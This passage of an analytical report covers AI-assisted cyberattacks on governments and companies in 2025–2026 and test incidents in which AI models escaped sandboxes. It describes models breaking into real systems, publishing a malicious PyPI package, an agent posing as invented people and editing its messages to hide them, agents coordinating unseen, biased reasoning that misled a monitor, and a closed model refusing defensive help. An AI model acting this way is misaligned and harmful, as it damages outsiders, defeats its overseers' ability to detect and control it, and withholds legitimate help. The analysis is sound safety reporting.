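The hackers broke into only a handful of the 30 organisations. Anthropic did not name them, and some security researchers complained that it had published no technical traces that other defenders could use to check the account. The company had reason to play the incident down because its own product did the hacking, but also to play it up because it warns of AI's dangers and sells AI for defence. The confirmed break-ins are probably the most reliable part of the account, and the percentage of "tactical work" done by AI the least, because there is no agreed unit for measuring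 such work.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including government bodies and emergency services, and to demand money from them. The criminal threatened to publish the data but did not lock it, so the victims could keep working.

### Mexico's agencies and Canada's export permits

The most detailed account of an AI-assisted break-in at a government comes from Gambit Security, an Israeli company. In February 2026 it reported that an unidentified hacker had used Claude to attack several Mexican public bodies for about a month, starting in December 2025. Gambit had found the hacker's conversations with Claude, which showed the model objecting to the requests at first and later complying. Gambit later estimated that Claude had run about three-quarters of the commands on the victims' machines.

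Gambit said the hacker took about 150 gigabytes, including files linked to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has around 130 million people, so that figure must count records, not individuals. Several of the bodies Gambit named, including the national electoral institute, said they had found no breach. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts, which supports the claim that Claude took part but does not show how much data the hacker took or from which agencies.

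The hacker also got into the office network of a water utility in Monterrey. According to Dragos, an industrial security company, Claude identified a system connected to the utility's machinery and tried to log in, but an ordinary password check stopped it. This was the closest the Mexican campaign came to going beyond theft and causing disruption.

Less is known about the Canadian case, but it is much better confirmed because the victim announced it. On 30 November 2026 the government said it had detected unauthorised activity on its networks over several weeks, apparently involving AI tools. On 25 November its foreign ministry had discovered a breach of the online system for export permits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Canada Detects AI-Enabled Cyberattack on Government Networks* (2026). The ministry restored the system on 28 November. Officials also took some websites, including the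 defence department's recruitment site, offline to install patches, according to Bureau of AI's *Canadian government networks hit by AI-enabled cyberattack that compromised data* (2026).

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, at first confirmed only "some data compromise" (Caruso-Moro, 2026, *Canada targeted in cyberattack, PM Carney says some data compromised*). The foreign minister, Anita Anand, then said about 125,000 documents were affected (SecurityWeek, 2026, *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack*). Export permits can show which companies sell sensitive goods and to whom, so they could be useful to a foreign intelligence service for years. Officials did not say who was responsible.

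Canada lost its permit system for about three days, whereas Costa Rica lost its customs system for more than two months. The Canadian closures were also largely the defenders' choice, as in Suisun City and Vermont. Officials did not explain how they recognised AI tools or how much those tools did. Canada's cyber agency, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Canada AI-Enabled Cyberattack on Government Networks* (2026), said that many of the techniques and vulnerabilities were well known, and that AI helped attackers find and use them faster, leaving organisations less time to respond. One would expect this if expertise had become easier to obtain.

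Governments other than Canada's may also have been affected. CircleID's *Canada Confirms Government Systems Breached in Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack* mentions similar incidents in Britain and at the European Commission. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that AI also played a part in recent intrusions into American systems.

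### Black October

In June 2026 intelligence agencies from five English-speaking allies warned that AI-enabled attacks on advanced systems were months away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter saying that hospitals, waterworks and others had a "limited window" to strengthen their defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of the signatories, unlike the intelligence agencies, sell AI or security products.

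By the end of October, security experts were calling the month "Black October". Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, describes the very different events the name covers: ordinary human mistakes, hackers who used AI to attack at machine speed, and AI models that entered real systems without anyone asking them to.

The clearest case of an attack run by AI began on 25 September. A hacker directed AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites over the next few weeks and did little else. The agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). Security researchers found that the hacker had used models from Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek and had spent about 5,000 dollars, or roughly 4 dollars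 for each attempt and 50 for each success.

At 4 dollars an attempt, it would cost a little over 100 dollars to try to break into all 27 of the Costa Rican bodies that the president said Conti had targeted. Government networks may be harder to enter than company websites, and attackers who get in still have more to do before they can lock up a finance ministry's systems. But the low price makes it much more plausible that a small gang could try every ministry in a country on the same night.

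In mid-October an autonomous agent attacked OpenCode, a platform for writing software with AI, for 48 hours without a break, according to the company's founder. The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4 percent of users and spent their money, as much as 1,700 dollars in some cases. A month later Google described an intrusion in the American aerospace sector that involved an AI hacking tool, according to *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Google also found Chinese and North Korean hackers using AI to analyse stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks.

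| Event, autumn 2026 | Public evidence that attackers used AI | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at about 100 companies | Strong: researchers identified the models and the cost | Intrusion |
| OpenCode | The founder's description | Theft from accounts |
| Aerospace intrusion | Google's investigation | Intrusion |
| Canada's permit system | The government's statement, without details | Theft of documents |
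| Leak of US homeland security staff records | None reported; an activist group claimed it | Exposure of personal data |
| Freezers at military bases | None reported; officials suspected Iran | Spoiled food |

The freezer attacks were the only ones in the table that did physical damage, and nobody has publicly linked them to AI. The cases with good evidence of AI use were break-ins and thefts. The Cloud One breach and the reported break-in at the FBI's crime database also came to light that autumn, but no public evidence shows that AI was needed for either. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with the idea that AI has so far made it easier to break into systems and has helped attackers less in causing the specific effects they want.

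### What 289 reports can show

*AI Hacking Incidents*, a public dataset, provides a wider sample. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 cyberattacks since 2023 in which somebody had stated or credibly suspected the use of AI. It grades the evidence for AI use in each one:

- Confirmed, in 146 cases, means that the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator stated that AI was used and had evidence such as recovered prompts.
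- Strong, in 110, means that a credible security firm or agency inferred it from traces, such as code that looked machine-written.
- Suspected, in 33, means that AI use was plausible but the evidence thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim.

Incidents in the dataset are also sorted by how much the AI did. The AI only assisted a person in 197 incidents, worked semi-autonomously in 67, and worked on its own in 25.

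| Year | Reported incidents | AI did some of the attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The share of incidents in which AI did attack work itself rose from none to 16 percent and then to 45 percent. The compilers warn that they count published reports, so their figures reflect what people noticed and wrote up, which can differ from what happened. By late 2026 journalists and security firms were looking hard for AI in every attack, so some of the growth must come from this increased attention. Only 57 incidents were reported by two or more independent publishers.

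The totals are also too low because AI companies can see misuse of their own services, but not of models that people download and run privately. The most careful attackers are therefore probably missing. The shift from AI-assisted to autonomous attacks may be more reliable than the change in the total, since greater attention would not necessarily increase reports of autonomous attacks more than reports of assisted ones, though it could, because autonomous attacks are more newsworthy.

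Many of the entries also have nothing to do with networks, such as fake video calls that persuaded employees to transfer money and romance scams with invented faces. Even the "confirmed" grade covers only the use of AI, not the damage, so the dataset can't show whether attacks are becoming more disruptive.

### Ten-year-old flaws in PHP

In October 2026 researchers using AI models disclosed two flaws, together known as "php2shell", in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites. Human reviewers had missed the flaws for about a decade. After the disclosure, defenders raced to install the patch while attackers tried to exploit the flaws first.

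| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 21 October | The flaws were public, and CISA had not yet seen anyone exploit them |
| 26 October | CISA listed them as under active attack |
| 29 October | Deadline for civilian federal agencies to fix their systems |

Attackers thus needed at most five days from CISA's first assessment, and possibly less, since CISA can list only the attacks it knows about. If 90 percent of machines get the patch within two weeks to three months, as Halstead and Righetti estimated, and a constant fraction of the unpatched machines gets it each day, about 44 percent would still lack it on day five at the two-week pace and 88 percent at the three-month pace. Either way, attackers would have had a very large number of targets.

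The deadline gave agencies three days, which is very little time to test a patch and install it. It applied only to civilian federal agencies, so a city like Suisun City, a state court or a private water company did not have to meet it. "Active attack" means that somebody had used the flaws against real systems, but most web servers are not closely connected to the machines that run a dispatch radio or a pump. The flaws mattered for governments mainly as a way into office networks.

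### Weaknesses in cryptography

A flaw in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, can affect every program that uses the same method, whereas a software flaw affects one program, even if that program is on most websites. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026).

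The companies did not name the methods or publish their techniques. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. The newer US "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and are unaffected. Both companies had been several years from adopting those standards but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

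They had told the US government first. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said jointly that recent AI advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in use. The same day the NSA issued an advisory urging operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to speed up their move to the new standards. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that it also told them to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. In the advisory, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

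British officials confirmed the discovery a day later. Ollie Whitehouse, of the National Cyber Security Centre, said it was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He distinguished it from a theoretical attack on next-generation cryptography that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Many people had confused the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before officials and the companies coordinated their messages.

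Outsiders had only hints to work from. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected them. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the two main families of public-key encryption, RSA and elliptic curves, were affected. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and considered the matter a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

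Cryptographers call a system "broken" if any attack on it works noticeably faster than the designers intended, even if nobody could carry it out. The best publicly known attack on P-256 with an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new attack needed only 2¹⁰⁰, a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still take about 40,000 years. If it needed 2⁷⁰, the same machine would finish in about 20 minutes. Both would count as a break, and it is not clear from the public statements which is closer to the truth. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. They could still be right if the weaknesses allow only attacks that are too slow to carry out.

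With a practical break, an enemy could read years of recorded government messages, and no later patch could make them secret again. The enemy could also forge the digital signatures that computers use to check that a software update is genuine. Forged signatures could let an attacker do with many trusted programs at once what NotPetya's makers did with one. The attacker would still have to deliver the false updates, but this is one of the few plausible ways a single discovery could cause the common-cause failure that a catastrophe would need.

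Replacing the cryptography in a hurry is also dangerous. Soghoian fears an upgrade without years of testing, and cites the American air traffic failure of November as an example of the havoc that network changes can cause. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards, has told organisations to speed up their plans, starting with high-risk and critical systems, and has promised a faster timetable for retiring the old methods.

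Officials also had to decide whether the research should continue. The NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' work in cryptography, according to two people cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). According to Soghoian's account of the same Reuters report, the NSA had already stopped the companies' research and wanted security clearances and a "first look" at any findings. Secrecy keeps such discoveries from attackers for a time. Anthropic and OpenAI replied that other countries' laboratories can make the same discoveries, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. Soghoian adds that the NSA also breaks codes, so it has a reason to leave some weaknesses unfixed.

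### Will attackers keep their advantage?

Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI was making old vulnerabilities cheaper to find and exploit, but defence had not sped up. Lake reports that Yang and other experts thought this imbalance could be temporary, because AI might eventually install urgent patches automatically without disrupting websites.

There are good reasons to expect AI to help defenders too. Halstead and Righetti noted that developers can use the same AI tools to remove flaws before they release software. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers used an AI model that July to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. No system in production was affected. NATO's defenders also use AI to look for weaknesses in their own networks, according to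 Konkel and DiMolfetta. In their open letter in August, the companies argued that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

Attackers may have a lasting advantage because some systems are updated slowly. A hospital scanner or a pump controller may run for 20 years, and its maker may have gone out of business. Defenders have to keep a service running while they repair it, whereas an attacker who crashes a machine by mistake can try another. AI models' safety rules can also hinder defenders. When an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, a closed American model refused to help the company defend itself, so its staff used an open Chinese one. Forlini cites this as an argument for open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees them as a source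 of widespread and possibly devastating attacks because hackers can download them too.

Much depends on whether automatic patching can be made safe. CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update, which crashed computers, spread as fast as defenders would want an urgent fix to spread. Releasing updates in stages reduces the risk of another such crash but leaves the machines updated last exposed for longer. Defenders might get both speed and safety if AI could first test each patch thoroughly on a copy of the customer's own system, but nobody has yet shown this working across a whole government.

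The advantage is therefore likely to last longer in some places than in others. Large technology companies could remove most of their exposure within a few years, because they control their own software and can update it in hours. Town governments, small states and old industrial plants may stay exposed much longer, and they run many of the services whose failure hurts people. Costa Rica's health fund, for example, was still installing protective software when Hive attacked it.

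## AI models in hacking tests, and the tests that reached real systems

Hackers who use AI rarely explain how, so attacks on real victims reveal only part of what the models can do. Laboratories and governments learn more by asking models to hack systems built for testing. In 2026, models in some of these tests also broke into the systems of real companies, which the tests were not designed to measure.

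### From single puzzles to simulated networks

In the simplest test, a capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide secret text (the flag) on a computer and ask the model to break in and read it. Anthropic started in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 such challenges, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The system card (the document a laboratory publishes about a new model's tests) for Anthropic's later model Mythos 5 also covered CyberGym and ExploitBench, which test whether a model can find new vulnerabilities.

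An intruder in a ministry has to find a way from the first machine to the next, collect passwords and remember what has already failed, whereas a hacking puzzle usually has one target. A cyber range, a simulated computer network, tests these skills together. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses two. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, according to NIST. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system, and the attack on it has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

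In May 2026 AISI reported that a new version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. The budget was up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

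Ten attempts is a small sample. Six successes are consistent with a true success rate from about 26 to 88 percent, and three with a rate from 7 to 65 percent. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, the model would need about 98 percent success at each step to finish 32 steps 60 percent of the time, but only about 84 percent to finish the seven industrial steps 30 percent of the time. The industrial steps therefore look harder for the model, though the designers may have made each one bigger.

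NIST has used The Last Ones to compare American and Chinese models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Stronger models, including Mythos 5, have appeared since AISI's May results, so those results are best read as a minimum for what current models can do.

### What the ranges leave out

AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences for the model. A model that completes Cooling Tower three times in ten has a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. But at a real plant, the first clumsy attempt might lead staff to disconnect the network. Real defenders are not always alert, though, as the Cloud One breach showed.

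On a range, the model starts with access to the network, which nobody outside an isolated military network has. Designers also build a range so that it can be solved, whereas a real waterworks may run on old equipment with no published manual and may not be reachable from the office network. At the Mexican water utility, a password check stopped Claude.

A model completes a range when it reaches the end of the attack path. An attacker who wanted to stop a city's ambulances for a day would also have to anticipate that dispatchers would switch to paper cards, and find a way to disrupt those too. AISI's two ranges don't test whether such fallbacks would hold, because they include no dispatchers, judges or engineers who can close a breaker by hand. High scores are good evidence that a model can spread through a network once inside, and Cooling Tower offers some evidence that it can interfere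 with machinery.

### Four sealed tests that were not sealed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar, and found three incidents within a day. It found a fourth in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

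In all four cases, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag challenge built by an outside company, Irregular. The instructions described a fictional scenario and stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. But a mistake in the set-up had left the internet open, and the instructions did not limit where Claude could look for the flag. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to give up. The command for giving up did not work because of another error in the set-up, and the model tried it seven more times. It also searched for other routes, found a machine belonging to an outside organisation and used a password stored there to take control of it. It read one person's private information. The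 run ended when the model ran out of tokens.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target and searched for anything else that belonged to the fictional company. It found a real company with almost the same name. It wrote in its reasoning that the website and its users were real, but assumed that the organisers had included them in the exercise. It copied user records and, in the most aggressive of four similar runs, apparently deleted a user's account. That run ended when the company's server stopped responding.

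The third model was an unreleased internal Anthropic model. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model then spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real. It concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It scanned roughly 9,000 addresses and then broke into one company's system, which it took to be part of the exercise. It stopped by itself when it recognised a real company's name.

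Mythos 5 went furthest, publishing a malicious program on PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software, because a document in the exercise suggested that the fictional target would install it. It needed an email address to open an account, and at one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number. Early on it reasoned that on the real internet this would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was probably in a simulation. The program was available for less than an hour, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms checking new software. One of these systems leaked login details, which the model used to enter that firm's live database.

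The known harm was therefore mostly to data. In July, Anthropic made contact with two of the first three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It later searched about 481 million records from many kinds of tests and training and found no other case as severe.

### Why the models carried on

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had believed what they were told. It was reassured that the internal model, the newest of the three it then knew about, had stopped when it realised its target was real. In September Anthropic withdrew much of this assessment and identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, meaning that they read the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness, meaning that they were willing to do harm to finish a task.

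The evidence on Mythos 5 came mostly from replaying the incident with changes. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the history, and the copies judged that 79 percent of the results came from real systems. The model could evidently recognise the signs of a real network under those conditions, but during the incident it had clearly labelled about 1 percent of the results as real.

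The researchers then added stronger signs that the network was real. At the point just before the model committed to publishing the program, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent. With or without these signs, it continued acting outside the exercise in about 45 percent of replays. It stopped taking its original route only when it was told outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated route in 22 percent of replays.

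Reminding the model which systems it was allowed to touch worked best just before it acted. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 percent of the time when three of its own turns came in between. Clear instructions would therefore have helped, but a model working for 30 hours takes hundreds of actions after reading them.

Opus 4.7 touched the website in about 69 percent of replays. That share fell to 23 percent when the researchers added a notice to the site that access was not permitted, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. Proof that the company was real made no difference, since the model already treated the company as real.

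When Anthropic replayed the incident from the point where the internal model had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. It might have stopped later in the others, but the original incident was still poor evidence that newer models can be relied on to stop.

Anthropic also used tools that read a model's internal activity, and found weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. These tools can produce false explanations, and the company treats the result as inconclusive.

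Earlier system cards recorded milder versions of both faults. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical but then reasoned its way into doing it in a simulated business, and that Mythos Preview searched a computer's running programs for users' passwords. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that newer models still sometimes reason this way, but much less often.

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to compare models more systematically. In one, the model could solve a hacking task only by going outside the permitted systems. In another, it could complete a coding or data task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed environment it worked in.

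| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking task | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 did unusually badly in the hacking task. The newest models did better, but no better than Opus 4.6, which is several generations older. The percentages probably overstate how often models would behave badly in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke them. In these tests, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

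Anthropic did not find a single cause. One likely contributor was that it left some exercises out of Mythos 5's final training that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish a task. The company had worried that these exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version trained without them more useful. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. An earlier version of the model that it trained further with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5.

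The biased reasoning also misled a monitor, another AI model that checks records afterwards for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, and about half when researchers removed the reasoning.

Nearly all of this information comes from Anthropic, the company whose models did the damage. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained on 2 September that Anthropic had not released its logs or fully answered most of his questions. The company has since published the Mythos 5 record and agreed to give METR wide access to its staff and records for an independent investigation. It also had strong reasons to keep calling the incidents operational failures, so revising that judgement makes its later account more credible.

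### The British test that deceived real people

AISI had its own incident in the same month. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had not told the models to use the internet only for that purpose or not to deceive people, because earlier models had not seemed to need telling. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to conclude that no permitted solution existed.

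According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In Anthropic's first search, six of 141,006 runs had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. The difference is less striking given that all of AISI's runs had an open connection, while few of Anthropic's may have, and that AISI's runs influenced one another.

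In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, then posed as several invented people to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also left notes on the developer site GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

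The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of another file opened it in an isolated environment. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and ended every run within an hour. They found no real-world harm, but in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

This case weakens one of Anthropic's reassurances. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment or coordination between agents in its own four incidents, but its assessment does not cover the British test, where one of the same models did both. AISI was unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, so the agent may have edited its messages to cover up what it knew was a real attack, or it may have thought the maintainer was part of an exercise.

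### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The incident at OpenAI was much larger. Its models had no open connection, but they got out by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. The agents were trying to do well on a hacking test.

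The investigators worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their report therefore can't show what happened before or after.

Anthropic later built a simplified copy of the incident, in which a model could find notes from other agents explaining how to attack a simulated Hugging Face. None of its eight released models carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to cheat on tasks did attack, in 38 percent of runs. This supports the idea that models learn this behaviour when flawed training exercises reward cheating, but it does not show that OpenAI's models learned it that way.

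CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### A false murder tip and unwanted government forms

None of these tests targeted a government. The closest cases were smaller incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026, some of which involved US government websites.

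On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one of them, a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form saying that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

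In a separate case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before sending them. Anthropic explained most of the incidents as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The company notified the federal, state and local agencies involved and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal tests, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). The disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

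A single false tip does almost no damage, and an ordinary spam filter caught this one. Thousands of false tips would be more serious, because detectives or dispatchers would have to read them to find the real ones. Many copies of an agent with a badly chosen task could flood a public service by accident, as worried residents did when they tested Connecticut's 911 system.

### Faulty tests, recklessness or loss of control?

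Testers' mistakes, the least alarming explanation, account for only part of what happened. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been sealed as intended, and this is probably true. The open connections let its models reach real systems, but they do not explain what the models did there. In some of AISI's runs, the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly. OpenAI's agents had to break through a working barrier. Better barriers are still worth having, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers do not expect security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

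Reckless pursuit of a task explains more of the evidence than hostile intent does. In every case with a detailed public account, the model was trying to finish its assigned task. Mythos 5 mostly stood down when the researchers told it plainly that a system was real, and Opus 4.7 mostly did so when they told it plainly that it had no permission. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to stop before it did any harm. Models with their own reasons to attack outsiders would have had little cause to behave this way.

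Others think people are starting to lose control of AI. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. Scientific American said the British case exposed a growing problem of control. They have a strong point, because hundreds of agents organised an attack that nobody had ordered, and Anthropic did not learn of its January incident until August.

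Part of the disagreement is about what "loss of control" means. It has already happened several times if it means that a model does serious things its owner neither wants nor notices. These cases offer little sign of loss of control in the stricter sense, where the owner can't stop the model after noticing. AISI shut down all its runs within an hour, and Anthropic found that Claude had not tried to copy itself elsewhere in any of the three incidents it described in July. A catastrophe would probably require a model that its owner can't stop, or unwanted and unnoticed actions in a system where stopping them within an hour would be too late.

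On both readings, the weakness is that the model treats restrictions as obstacles. Such a model can be dangerous without hostile aims, and the danger grows with its skill. Mythos 5 spent most of its run failing to register an account, which slowed the attack. A more skilled model that treated restrictions the same way would have done more harm before anyone noticed.

### Would a model choose to attack a state?

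None of these incidents shows a model singling out a government as a target. The targets were mostly companies that happened to have the wrong name or address, and the police website came up at random. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. The models also showed no sign of seeking disruption for its own sake. They looked for passwords and records because those might lead to the flag, and keeping a power station off would not help them find it.

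This is weak evidence that no model ever would. Anthropic acknowledges that models may come to recognise tests and behave better in them, and that its pre-release checks gave no warning of anything this severe. A model with hostile aims and enough patience would have good reason to hide them in a hacking exercise, so the tests more easily catch careless models than careful ones.

The incidents do make it more plausible that a person could use a model to attack a state, for example by telling it that a real ministry's network is a practice range. Mythos 5's behaviour suggests that a cover story like the one in the espionage campaign of September 2025 can be very effective, because a model that believes it is in an exercise may explain away a great deal of evidence that it is not. Anthropic thinks training may contribute to this, since models spend much of it in simulated environments and may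 come to expect them.

The notice deterred Opus 4.7 because the model treated the owner's permission as necessary. A military agent built to attack an enemy's networks would have to ignore such notices, so its restraint would depend on distinguishing its targets from other systems that also forbid access. Opus 4.7 could not reliably tell a fictional company from a real one with nearly the same name.

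An accidental intrusion could be dangerous if it reached the wrong network. Anthropic took seven months to discover an intrusion that its own model carried out in January 2026. If a model in an American laboratory's test had entered a Russian or Chinese military system that month and gone undetected for as long, officials there would have seen an intrusion from the United States and had to guess its purpose. If they had asked the US government, nobody could have told them it was an accident, because the laboratory itself would not have known about it.

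## Whether a cyberattack leads to war: crisis games and real disputes

Officials who find a foreign intruder in a military network have to decide who sent the intruder, why, and how to respond. If they respond with armed force, people die in the war even if the cyberattack damaged nothing. Escalation to war is therefore the most direct way a cyberattack could lead to a million deaths. Lawfare's *Managing Escalation Under Layered Cyber Deterrence*, which draws on the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, uses "escalation" more broadly to include diplomatic, economic and information pressure. Expelling an ambassador counts as escalation in that sense, but a catastrophe would require armed force.

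### Four routes to war

A government that knows who attacked it and considers the damage serious may deliberately retaliate with force to punish that attacker or deter future attackers.

The victim of a cyberattack may also blame the wrong state. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into Pentagon networks, and some officials suspected the Iraqi government. Investigators traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. Attackers can also plant false clues, as Russian military hackers did when they disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics with code made to look North Korean.

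A government may correctly identify an intruder but mistake spying for preparation to attack. It may also fear losing its own weapons unless it uses them first. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) considers this pressure possible even if the enemy's cyberweapons would not work.

Real disputes offer evidence about deliberate retaliation but very little about the fear of losing nuclear weapons, so researchers study that fear with games. In a Texas National Security Review interview, *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability Cyber and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider called it "kind of irresponsible" to reason from Pearl Harbor or the attacks of 11 September 2001. Schneider prefers to start from how cyber operations have worked in ordinary conflicts and apply that to nuclear forces. In a related paper, Schneider (2026) argues that a network's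 layout affects which route to war is most likely. A few central command nodes make a network efficient but give an enemy a reason to attack them, while complex networks that serve several purposes make accidents and misreadings more likely.

### Albania breaks with Iran

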